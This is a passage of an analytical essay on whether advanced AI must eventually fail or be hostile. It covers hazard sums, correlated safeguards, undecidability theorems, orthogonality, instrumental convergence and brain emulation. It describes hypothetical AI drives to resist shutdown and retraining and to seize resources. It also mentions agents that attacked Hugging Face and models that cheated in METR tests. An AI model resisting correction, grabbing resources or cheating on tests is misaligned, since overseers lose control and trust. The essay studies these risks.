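*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) uses this product to analyse whether anything could survive for ever. If the hazard is constant, the product shrinks towards zero, so failure is certain eventually. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a failure within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Anders Sandberg later helped with the attempt to formalise Landry's argument.

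But the hazard p_t may change over time. If every p_t is below 1, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of getting through every period without a failure is at most e^(−Σp_t), which is zero if the hazards p_t have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some date add up to less than a half, so a machine that reaches that date has less than a one-half chance of failing later. The machine has some chance of reaching that date, because it has to get through only a finite number of periods first. It therefore has some chance of never failing.

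Three invented cases show how much depends on the way the hazard changes:

| Hazard in each year | Sum over all time | Chance of failure within 1,000 years | Chance of failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | Infinite | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% at first, then 1% smaller each year | 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | Infinite | 0.7% | 100% |

In the last row, failure is eventually certain, yet the machine would be safer for the first 1,000 years than either of the others. The chance of failure would take more than 10³⁰⁰ years to reach one half, and the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before then. A proof that failure is certain in infinite time therefore need not worry anyone. Even if failure were proved avoidable, people could still have reason to worry, because a 9.5 per cent chance of human extinction would be appalling.

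Anyone claiming that a harmful failure must come eventually has to show that the risk of one does not fall fast enough over time to leave a chance of avoiding it forever. For the claim to matter, they also have to show that the risk adds up to a lot within a period people care about.

A friend quoted in Ellen's essay finds it hard to believe that the hazards could fall fast enough, because people would have to align AGI, then its more advanced successor, and so on without end, with no system ever turning out misaligned. But endless repetition alone doesn't make a failure certain. Suppose the first system has a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned, and each aligned system builds a successor with a tenth of its own risk. The hazards are then 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on, which add up to about 1.1 per cent even over an infinite number of generations. Whether better AI systems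 would be better at keeping their successors aligned is unknown.

Some risks fall as people learn from past failures. Flying has become far safer over the decades because investigators work out why planes crash, and manufacturers and airlines then change their designs and procedures. But people could learn from crashes because no crash ended aviation. If an AI failure could kill everyone, engineers would have to learn from smaller failures and near misses. Even then, a new system might fail in a way that no earlier one did.

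Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, focused on what he considered the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He concluded that people can at best make AI safer, never 100 per cent safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Nothing could meet that standard. A world without AI isn't 100 per cent safe from asteroids or pandemics, and advanced AI might help prevent some disasters as well as cause others. A sensible assessment would compare the total risk with AI to the total risk without it.

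A century of safe operation would give people hardly any evidence about whether a machine was certain to fail eventually or likely to last for ever. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the machine has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the century without a failure. If the hazard starts at that level but shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the chance is 94 per cent.

### Safeguards that fail together

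The obvious way to reduce a hazard is to add safeguards. Suppose a machine has five safeguards, each of which fails in 1 per cent of years, and it does serious harm only if all five fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of serious harm is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, in any given year and about 10 per cent over a billion years.

With a fixed number of safeguards, the hazard is still constant, so a failure is certain in infinite time. Sandberg and Armstrong considered an entity that keeps backup copies of itself in different places and replaces any copy it loses, and showed that a slow increase in the number of copies is enough to avoid this certainty. If each copy has a chance μ of being destroyed in each period, the chance of losing N independent copies together is μ^N. The entity has some chance of surviving forever if N grows as log_a t, where t is time and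 a is any number between 1 and 1/μ.

For example, suppose μ is 1 per cent a year, and the entity starts with one copy and adds another each time its age doubles. It then has 10 copies after 1,000 years and 20 after a million. The hazards over all time add up to just over 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the first year.

All of this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If the machine with five safeguards also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of something disabling all five at once, such as a fault in their shared power supply, the hazard rises to about 1 in 10,000, a million times higher than before. The chance of a failure would then be about 10 per cent over 1,000 years and 63 per cent over 10,000. Adding a sixth safeguard on the same power supply would make almost no difference.

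Sandberg and Armstrong expected the main risk in practice to come from causes that affect every copy. Some of these are faults in the backup system, such as failing to notice that a copy has been lost. An entity could reduce the risk from such faults by running several independent backup systems. Adding copies does not help against an outside cause that destroys them all.

In the online debate about Landry's thesis, one critic suggested that a superintelligence could protect its values with 100 layers of defence. If one layer failed, the other 99 would report the failure and the machine would replace the layer. To change the machine's values, selection would have to corrupt all 100 layers at once. If the layers were independent and each failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of all 100 failing at once would be one in 10²⁰⁰.

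No engineer would believe that number, because if one mind designed all the layers, they would probably share its blind spots, and the chance of a shared blind spot is surely far greater than one in 10²⁰⁰. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, so they were far from independent.

The same critic had a better idea, a mind made of 100 parts that must all agree before it acts. Only one part learns at a time. If learning leads that part to propose something terrible, the unchanged parts block the proposal and replace the part. This would help against values that drift as a machine learns, but not against a flaw that all 100 parts had from the start.

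### Errors in bits and errors in the world

Redundancy can work very well. Sandberg gave an early example in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025). When the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to build a bigger computer, people told him it would always be broken because the valves used at the time kept failing. He proved that he could replace each logic gate, the basic unit of a computer's circuits, with three gates that take a majority vote.

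If each gate is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the vote itself never fails, the majority is wrong only when at least two gates are. The chance of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. If three of these groups vote in turn, the error rate falls to about 1 in 4 million. Voting helps only if the parts are good enough to begin with. If each gate were wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 65 per cent of the time.

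Sandberg believed AI might have a similar threshold. Once AI systems were reliable enough, people could combine several into one that hardly ever failed. He did not know where the threshold was, but he thought AI might cross it within a few years.

Critics of Landry's thesis rely on the same idea. One pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by staying well within what they can manage and devoting extra resources to backups, so that small errors cancel out before they build up. The critic expected a superintelligence to be better at this than people are.

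Ellen accepts that redundancy, such as checksums, works for bits, the ones and zeros in a computer's memory. He also agrees that backups work well in aeroplanes, where the software isn't constantly changing. But he thinks errors become harder to define at higher levels of a system. A bit is wrong if it is 0 and should be 1. When a machine changes the world, somebody has to decide which of its many effects count as errors, and some errors may spread before anyone notices them.

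Suppose three copies of an AI system vote on whether a new kind of chemical plant will hurt anyone over the next century. If the harm would come from a reaction that none of them knows about, they will all vote that the plant is safe, and nothing in the vote will look wrong.

Landry and Ellen give Boeing as an example of such a failure. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Boeing and its regulator had already tightened their controls after two other 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Luckily, nobody was sitting beside the panel. They argue that control fails wherever nobody thought to look. A worker might forget the bolts because of a text message, and an inspector might miss the mistake because of a quarrel at home that morning. No designer of the controls can list every such combination in advance.

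The example is good evidence against the view that enough checking makes failure impossible, but weaker evidence that failures accumulate until they end in catastrophe. The plane landed, the regulator grounded similar aircraft for inspection, and airlines found and tightened loose bolts on some of them. The system of checks had missed an error and then corrected it, as would happen in a system whose risk of failure falls over time.

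Landry and Ellen would answer that self-improving AI differs from every earlier engineering problem because the machine keeps learning and so keeps producing unknown factors. They argue that with aircraft, each thing engineers learn makes the problem easier. But a machine that learns can also learn about its own faults. Ellen is right that a vote can't correct an error nobody recognises, so the dispute is about how often such errors would be both deadly and irreversible, and neither side has an estimate of that.

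Sandberg takes this kind of failure seriously too. In the interview he described a future in which every AI system serves its owner well, but the systems' interactions push the world towards something no one chose. The price of nickel might rise until companies start mining asteroids for it, and nobody could really explain why. Someone who checked any single system would find nothing wrong. He compared this to a market, which can produce bubbles and crashes that none of the traders want.

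### What the undecidability theorems prove

Landry also relies on a mathematical result. He told a critic that no program can predict, even approximately and within a relevant time, whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being aligned. This claim resembles Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, but is stronger.

The halting problem is to tell whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general method can do this for every program and input. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses this result to prove that no general method can tell whether a program will harm people.

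Their proof starts by supposing that such a method exists. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T halts. The new program harms people exactly when T halts. We could therefore use the method to determine whether any program halts. Since that is impossible, the method cannot exist.

Rice's theorem is more general. It covers any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. It states that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this would apply to intelligence as well as harmfulness, so people might be unable to tell that a superintelligence had arrived.

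Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that safety may depend on how a machine computes as well as on what it computes. Two programs might give the same harmless answer, but one might first write a dangerous secret to its memory, where someone could read it before the program erases it. Rice's theorem does not cover a property that distinguishes between two such programs. Fox concludes that it remains open whether a general method could identify contained machines, although he suspects none could.

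A more important limit of these theorems is that they rule out only a method that works on every possible program. A method might fail on some programs and still work on the one people want to build. Nobody can solve the halting problem in general, but anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will halt. Yampolskiy accepts that engineers can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses and never learns.

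Engineers could also choose to build only machines that a checker has proved safe. If the checker returned "don't know" whenever it couldn't find a proof, it would reject many harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one. The theorems allow this because they rule out only a method that is right about every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers use mathematical proofs to check software for tasks such as train scheduling. They doubt that such proofs could cover a superintelligence, which would respond to the whole state of the world. Landry similarly argues that an AGI counts as an arbitrary program because nobody can predict what it will learn.

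Proving that an advanced AI is safe would be extremely hard, but a proof can sometimes cover everything a machine might learn. For example, a lift's control system could learn when people go to lunch, while a fixed part of it prevented the doors from opening between floors. Engineers could prove that the fixed part works whatever the rest of the system learns. However, "the doors stay shut between floors" is easy to define, whereas nobody has an exact definition of "does not harm humanity" or a complete model of the world to test it in. This is a serious obstacle, but it comes from the complexity of people and the world, and Rice's theorem does not imply that it is permanent.

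Landry's version also overextends the theorem by applying it to limited periods. Anyone can find out whether a program will print the word "fire" within its first million steps by running it for a million steps. Predicting what a machine will do to the world in a hundred years is much harder, but not because the question is undecidable.

Being unable to prove that a program is harmless doesn't make it likely to cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but they add that this confidence might not be justified with a superintelligence. In that case, the danger would come from the machine's power and goals, and the theorem doesn't quantify that danger.

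### The same arguments applied to people

The hazard formula does not depend on whether a system is organic, and the workers and inspectors in the Boeing example were human. If, for illustration, the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of one within a century would be about 63 per cent. Governments keep changing, learning and replacing their leaders, and one mistake could be irreversible. A reader of Ellen's essay replied that humanity also seems to be a perpetual learning machine, "so the same logic applies".

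The theorems apply to people too. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine", meaning that he can carry out any program by hand. If a clerk follows a rule book exactly, with as much paper and time as he needs, no general method can tell, for every possible rule book, whether he will ever reach an instruction to hurt someone. Yampolskiy quotes a similar point from Yudkowsky, who warned that anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible mind, including human beings, some of whom are nice.

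A defender of the claim could accept all this and argue that the hazard is much higher for machines because they change faster. If each change to a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an institution that changed its rules ten times a year would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one each year, while an AI system that changed itself a thousand times a day would have a chance of about 31 per cent. Electronic circuits are much faster than neurons and software is far easier to edit than a brain, so part of this difference comes from the material.

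A machine that can change a thousand times a day doesn't have to, and one that thinks faster can also spend more thought on checking each change. People can also stop a digital system from changing at all, which no one can do with a living brain. One participant in the online debates described how a civilisation could preserve a petabyte of data for a very long time by keeping several copies in different parts of the world, comparing them regularly and replacing any that were damaged. A program stored this way could be identical after a thousand years, whereas a king who wants his laws to last has to rely on heirs who may change them. However, the program would contain no information about what had happened since it was stored.

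## Whether a mind's goals depend on what it is made of

A program could survive for a thousand years if its owners kept copying it onto new computers, and every computer that worked properly would do the same calculations and get the same answers. People who think that design determines how an artificial mind behaves can start from this fact.

### The same program on different machines

What a digital computer does next depends on its program, its inputs and whatever it has stored from earlier. In symbols,

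output = F(program, inputs, stored state),

where the stored state includes any random numbers the program uses. The chip does not appear in the formula. So if one AI system helps a burglar and another refuses, and both run on working computers, the reason must lie in their programs, their inputs or their history.

Turing's clerk, who can carry out any program with pencil and paper, extends the argument to a living thing. Suppose someone gave him a printout of a language model, including the billions of numbers set by its training, and he worked through it by hand. He would write down the same reply as a data centre running the model. If that reply was a plan for a bank robbery, silicon could not be the reason. If each word took a trillion sums and each sum took him ten seconds, he would finish one word about every 317,000 years.

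A machine's body can affect its inputs, as when a sensor detects that a robot's motor is overheating. But the program determines how the robot responds, such as by stopping to cool down or by pushing someone out of the shade to take their place.

A language model can occasionally pick a different word when run on a different chip, because chips can round long sums differently. There is no reason to expect these tiny differences to make the model more hostile on one kind of chip than on another.

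Engineers also have to work to keep programs separate from hardware. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) points out that computers must constantly correct errors so that every 1 stays a 1. He also describes what happened without this separation in the 1990s, when Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the evolved circuits worked only because of where their parts lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. All these chips were silicon, so running on silicon does not by itself make a program independent of its hardware.

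The argument therefore covers minds that run as digital programs, and it shows that their material does not make them hostile. It leaves open whether a computer could have every goal a human brain can have, because a brain might not run a program that anyone could move to a computer.

### What the orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

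Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a superintelligence could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent one with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. A summary of Bostrom's paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) applies the thesis to any possible agent, "artificial or natural".

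If AI were inherently unfriendly, no intelligent machine could have a friendly final goal and keep to it. The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could at least have such a goal. Bostrom accepts that people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare.

The thesis concerns what is possible and gives no estimate of how likely that is. Bostrom explicitly says that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans. He also guesses that it would be easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. That guess made sense when people imagined programmers writing a goal by hand, but it is less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing. Heylighen's view that capable agents absorb many human values is a better objection to the guess than to the thesis.

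Some philosophers object to the thesis itself. They think there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover, and that anyone who fully grasped them would want to act on them. If they are right, no superintelligence could care only about sand.

Bostrom replies that the philosopher David Hume thought beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. A machine might grasp a moral truth but act on a stronger desire, or it might plan superbly without ever forming moral beliefs. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan cleverly, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

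This reply works because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. A critic can still argue that a perfectly rational mind would be good, but a machine needs only the narrower skill to be dangerous. Even if the objection were right, it wouldn't support the view that AI is inherently unfriendly, because it would mean that the most intelligent machines would be the kindest.

Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his cases is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI supports the idea that intelligence doesn't determine goals, but it would need unlimited computing power, so it provides little evidence about which combinations of the two people can build. Armstrong therefore also argues that physically possible agents could have such goals.

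### Means that suit almost any end

Even a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to do harm. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His best-known example is a robot whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. More computing power would help it win more games, and it would win none while switched off. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he warned that such a robot, if carelessly designed, would resist being turned off.

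Bostrom turned the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue survival, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because these would raise their chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which disables anyone who might switch it off, is an example.

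People behave in much the same way. A nurse and a drug dealer want very different things from life, but both want money and both look before they cross the road. A father who loved his children would refuse a pill that made him stop loving them, even if he would feel no regret afterwards. Omohundro compared the drives of machines to those of humans and animals in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website, Self-Aware Systems. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that filling in a tax return helps people in modern societies with many different goals, but hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

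Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to fear any powerful agent, including organic ones. It may work somewhat differently in software. Most people value survival for its own sake, but a program that can copy itself need not protect any one copy. Bostrom expects such a program to give more priority to keeping its goals. It might let someone unplug a server but still resist retraining.

The Utrecht research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), objected that the argument assumes an agent's goals always justify its means. A simple inequality shows what this objection gets right. Suppose an agent can take a resource that other people need. It has reason to do so if

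aV > c + wh,

where a is the increase in its chance of reaching its goal, V is how much it values the goal, c is what taking the resource would cost it, h is the harm to others and w is how much it cares about that harm. Let a be 0.05, V be 100, c be 1 and h be 10. An agent that cares nothing for others compares 5 with 1 and takes the resource. An agent with w above 0.4 leaves it alone.

The critics are right that an agent with enough concern for others would not behave like the chess robot. Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for this, so the disagreement is about how reliably people can build that concern into a machine. The same inequality also applies to humans, such as a property developer who wants his neighbour's garden.

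Bostrom notes that an agent may gain little by expanding if it lacks technology that makes expansion easy, or if it has equally powerful rivals. Intelligence can also be a waste. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. But even a machine with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then gather more and more resources to check that it had 32, as long as checking had no downside for it.

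Cooperation is also useful for many goals, and some people hope this will keep intelligent machines well behaved. It may, while the machines are weak. If c were 6 in the example, even an agent that cared nothing for others would leave the resource alone. Once the agent became strong enough to bring c down to 1, it would take the resource. Bostrom gives the same warning about machines that promote human welfare only because doing so currently serves their goals.

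### Expecting catastrophe without blaming silicon

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth. They want governments to stop the race to build one.

Some people who warn that AI could be deadly attribute the danger to how it is trained rather than to what it is made of. Many different goals could lead a system to behave in ways that earn the same high scores in training. Developers cannot choose which of these goals the system ends up with, and they cannot yet identify it by inspecting the billions of numbers that training has set. If the goal differs from the intended one, the difference may not matter until the system is powerful or meets a situation unlike its training. Systems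 with very different goals would tend to seek the same resources, a tendency called instrumental convergence. This makes a strange goal deadly, because people use energy and materials that the system could use for something else.

Their main analogy comes from organic life. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it gave people a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for energy. People now make sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. This mismatch arose in organic brains, so if the analogy is good evidence about AI, it is also evidence that the problem doesn't come from silicon.

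Critics reply that the analogy is too gloomy. Developers can test a model in thousands of situations, examine it inside and train it again, whereas natural selection involved no planning and no inspection of brains. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers may learn little from such tests about how a system will act once it is too powerful to correct. Neither side's case depends on what the system is made of. If a company grew a superintelligent mind from living neurons and shaped its goals by the same blind method, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the same reason to fear it.

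### Digital minds and mortal ones

A mind's material matters more to its abilities than to its goals. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) contrasts digital computation with what he calls mortal computation. A mortal computer learns to use the quirks of its own hardware, and what it has learned dies with that hardware. It can pass on its knowledge only by having another machine imitate its answers, much as a pupil learns from a teacher, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

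Digital machines can skip it. Suppose a company makes n copies of a model whose connections have strengths W, and each copy studies different data. If copy i changes its strengths by Δᵢ, the company can then give every copy the strengths

W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n.

Each copy now has some of what all the others learned. This works because a given connection has the same function in every copy. The connections in two human brains don't match in this way, so averaging them would not combine what the two people know. According to Claremont McKenna College's account of one of his talks, Hinton thinks this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

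But digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, according to CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre. Mortal machines could use far less power and cheaper parts.

Hinton's distinction supports the idea that AI could become much more capable than people, but not that non-organic minds are hostile, because it doesn't divide minds into organic and non-organic. The mortal computers he describes could be machines with no living cells, and Thompson's silicon circuits had some of the same limits. Averaging, like copying, spreads good traits as well as bad ones.

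### Whether a brain could work in another material

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, argues that human-like AI on digital computers is not feasible, leaving aside whether it is possible in principle. She considers what a system does to be independent of its material in practice if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and that people could feasibly carry out in a fundamentally different material.

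She thinks the brain fails this test because it had to run on little energy. A brain uses about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster may use 2 megawatts, roughly 120,000 times as much. The way to carry information with the least energy is to use what a material already does. For example, someone who signals only by raising or lowering an arm sends one bit at a time. If an observer can tell 16 different angles apart, each position carries four bits, but the code no longer works with an object that can't bend in the same way. Digital computers use little of what their material can do and spend energy keeping the rest from interfering, for example by running fans.

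Neurons, by contrast, use their chemistry as well as their electrical signals. Nitric oxide, for example, is a gas that passes through cell membranes and carries signals over a wide area. Chirimuuta argues that a computer model of the brain without such details would lack some of the brain's abilities, while one that included them would take far too much energy to run. She concludes that human-like AI is feasible only with living tissue, which engineers can't yet build for the purpose.

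This inference is plausible, but nobody has established it by measurement. Chirimuuta says researchers have yet to estimate how much computing power a model of a brain circuit would need if it included chemical signals. She also mentions a greatly simplified model of part of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail a brain's abilities require.

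A defender of the claim can build a good argument on her paper. Human kindness is something the human brain does. If brain-like function is impractical outside living tissue, human kindness may be too, and digital minds will then lack it however carefully people train them.

For this argument to work, kindness would have to depend on the chemical details that a computer leaves out, and a machine would have to be kind in the human way to be safe. Chirimuuta does not argue that kindness depends on those details. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, ordinary software with no nitric oxide shared its food once its programmers had made a partner's hunger count as its own. Chirimuuta also allows that digital networks may have an "alien form of information processing" that deserves to be called intelligence, but an alien mind could be either dangerous or harmless.

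The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to work like brains to do it, so her argument may offer only limited reassurance, though machines that can't match a human brain might be less of a threat.

### Consciousness is a separate matter

A being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being. Seth argues that consciousness probably requires life, a view he calls biological naturalism. In his account, a brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its guesses, emotions come from similar guesses about the state of the body, and this guessing evolved to help keep the body alive. Even a single neuron constantly rebuilds and repairs itself, so Seth finds no clear line between what a brain does and what it is. The line is clear in a computer because engineers deliberately separate its software from its hardware.

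He adds that simulating something does not always produce it. A computer that simulates a rainstorm does not get wet. If consciousness is like rain in this way, even a perfect simulation of a brain might feel nothing.

Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026) that consciousness can arise in very different materials. They reason that the observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so if only one in a billion ever produces a technological civilisation, there will be a thousand such civilisations. Those species probably differ in their chemistry. Some might use other amino acids, or have silicon in their molecules and sulphuric acid instead of water. If only beings with our chemistry were conscious, humans would be suspiciously lucky to be among them.

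Nobody has met any of these species, so the argument rests on estimates and on the principle that we should not assume we are special without evidence. Seth could reply that his account of life is some evidence that we are. But he disagrees with Pober and Schwitzgebel less than the titles of their papers suggest. Seth denies that only carbon-based life can be conscious, and Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that silicon parts probably could not reproduce everything a human neuron does. Pober would assume that present computer chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel would keep an open mind.

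The goals that matter for safety concern what a system does, so none of this decides whether machines are friendly. For goals in this sense, a simulation is much closer to the real thing. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but a computer that simulates a chess player really does play chess. If it simulated an agent guarding a power supply and controlled a real robot arm, the arm would push people away. Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise define complex goal-seeking as a pattern of behaviour that need not involve consciousness.

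Even if Seth is right that no chip will ever feel anything, a machine could still pursue goals that harm people or goals that help them. A conscious machine could also be kind or cruel, as conscious people can. Consciousness and friendliness may be indirectly connected. Graziano thinks consciousness helps make people sociable, and Seth allows that some forms of intelligence might need it. But Graziano's point is about one way to produce good behaviour, and Seth's is about how capable an unconscious machine could become.

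### What material can change

The most defensible view is that a mind's material is relevant to its goals but does not determine them. Material affects which designs people can practically build and how much power those designs give a machine.

So material mostly affects a and c in the earlier inequality, aV > c + wh. A machine that thinks quickly and copies itself easily has more ways to reach its goal, so taking a resource may help it more than it would help Turing's clerk. As in Landry's point about the air, a machine that doesn't breathe also loses less by polluting the atmosphere, which lowers c. At the same level of concern, w, such a machine is more likely than a person to do harm.

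Digital hardware can also make a machine safer. It needs a lot of electricity, which people can cut off while they still control the supply. Developers can save a model, test it in thousands of simulated emergencies and then restore the original, which nobody can do with a brain. A mortal computer could not be copied exactly, which would prevent it from copying itself out of a laboratory but would also prevent its makers from testing an exact copy.

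Material may influence a mind's goals indirectly. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has described a "hardware lottery", in which some research ideas succeed partly because they suit the chips that happen to be available. Today's chips suit very large neural networks, and nobody can simply read such a network's goals. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how dangerous this is, hardware has helped make the problem worse. But developers can train different networks on the same chips, and METR found that models running on such chips cheated at different rates.

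A defender could still argue that every powerful mind people can practically build from non-living material will care too little about humans. If true, this would be nearly as bad as friendly AI being impossible in principle. To make this case, the defender would have to identify a kind of concern that chips cannot support, and then show that no other kind would be enough to keep people safe.

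## Cases that separate material from design

People who compare humans with present AI systems can mistake an effect of design for an effect of material, because humans and these systems differ in both. A customer could make the same mistake in a shop that sells milk only in glass bottles and vinegar only in plastic ones, by concluding that plastic makes drinks sour. Humans have bodies, parents and childhoods as well as living brains, while language models run on chips and learned from text and then from scores. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), modern AI architectures are fundamentally different from brains, despite the similar terminology.

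Testing whether a mind's unfriendliness to humans comes from its material or its design would mean changing one while keeping the other the same.

| Material | Human-like design | Non-human design |
|---|---|---|
| Organic | Humans | Crocodiles; living neurons wired to a video game |
| Not organic | A human brain copied into a computer (imagined) | Language models |

If material determines how minds treat people, the minds in each row should behave alike, but if design does, the similarities should appear within each column.

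Crocodiles have living cells and a metabolism fairly like ours, but they sometimes eat people, so living tissue doesn't guarantee concern for humans. A defender of the claim could still hold that all artificial minds are unfriendly, since that doesn't require all organic minds to be friendly. Testing whether artificial minds must be unfriendly would require reproducing a friendly mind in a non-organic material.

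### What a copied brain would contain

Whole brain emulation aims to copy a brain into a computer. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons, and a simulation if it just gives the same outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would remember the holiday or report that it couldn't.

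A simulation of a kind person is therefore a poor test of the claim, because it might be kind only in situations like those in the diary, and it would still have the design of a language model.

To emulate a brain, researchers would first record how its neurons respond while the subject is alive. After the subject died, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. This would produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. A computer model would then need rules for when each neuron fires and how its connections change with learning, as well as a real or simulated body. Nobody knows how much more it would need. Hormones might matter, and so might glia, the cells that support neurons.

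Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that machines with an architecture like ours would be easier to align. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines another hope, that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking while people develop powerful AI. This second hope assumes that a trustworthy person would still be trustworthy as a copy.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

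In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips one by one. Each chip takes in the signals its neuron received and sends out the signals the neuron would have sent. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can exchange digital signals directly. At the end there are no neurons left, but the chips still control the same body.

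Suppose the person is a woman who always hands in lost wallets. Replacing her first neuron doesn't change the signals that reach any other neuron, so her muscles move as before and she still hands in the wallet. The same is true of every later replacement. If friendliness is a matter of what a mind tends to do, she can't lose it at any step.

Chalmers had the harder task of showing that she would stay conscious. If the final system felt nothing, her experiences must have faded along the way or vanished when a single neuron was replaced. If they faded, then halfway through she might see pale pink while sincerely insisting that she saw bright red. Chalmers finds this implausible but doesn't claim to have ruled it out. He doesn't need to argue that she would stay friendly, because he stipulates that the chips preserve all her behavioural dispositions.

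A defender can reject that stipulation. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world where only neurons, glia and similar cells can be organised in the way consciousness requires. Kindness could also require an organisation that only such cells can have, and Chirimuuta's doubts about copying the brain's chemistry make this a reasonable worry.

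But if the woman did become cruel, it would be because some chip failed to do what its neuron had done. A living neuron that failed in the same way would have the same effect. A stroke, for example, can make a gentle man aggressive by damaging his neurons.

Real copies would contain errors. Small random errors might largely cancel out, but an error shared by every simulated neuron would not. A reader of the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) gave the example of LSD, which can transform a person's behaviour at a dose of about 100 micrograms. Another reader asked whether an imperfect copy of a human would lose its abilities or its alignment first. Nobody knows, but a copy that became confused before it became cruel would be much less dangerous than one that became cruel while it was still clever.

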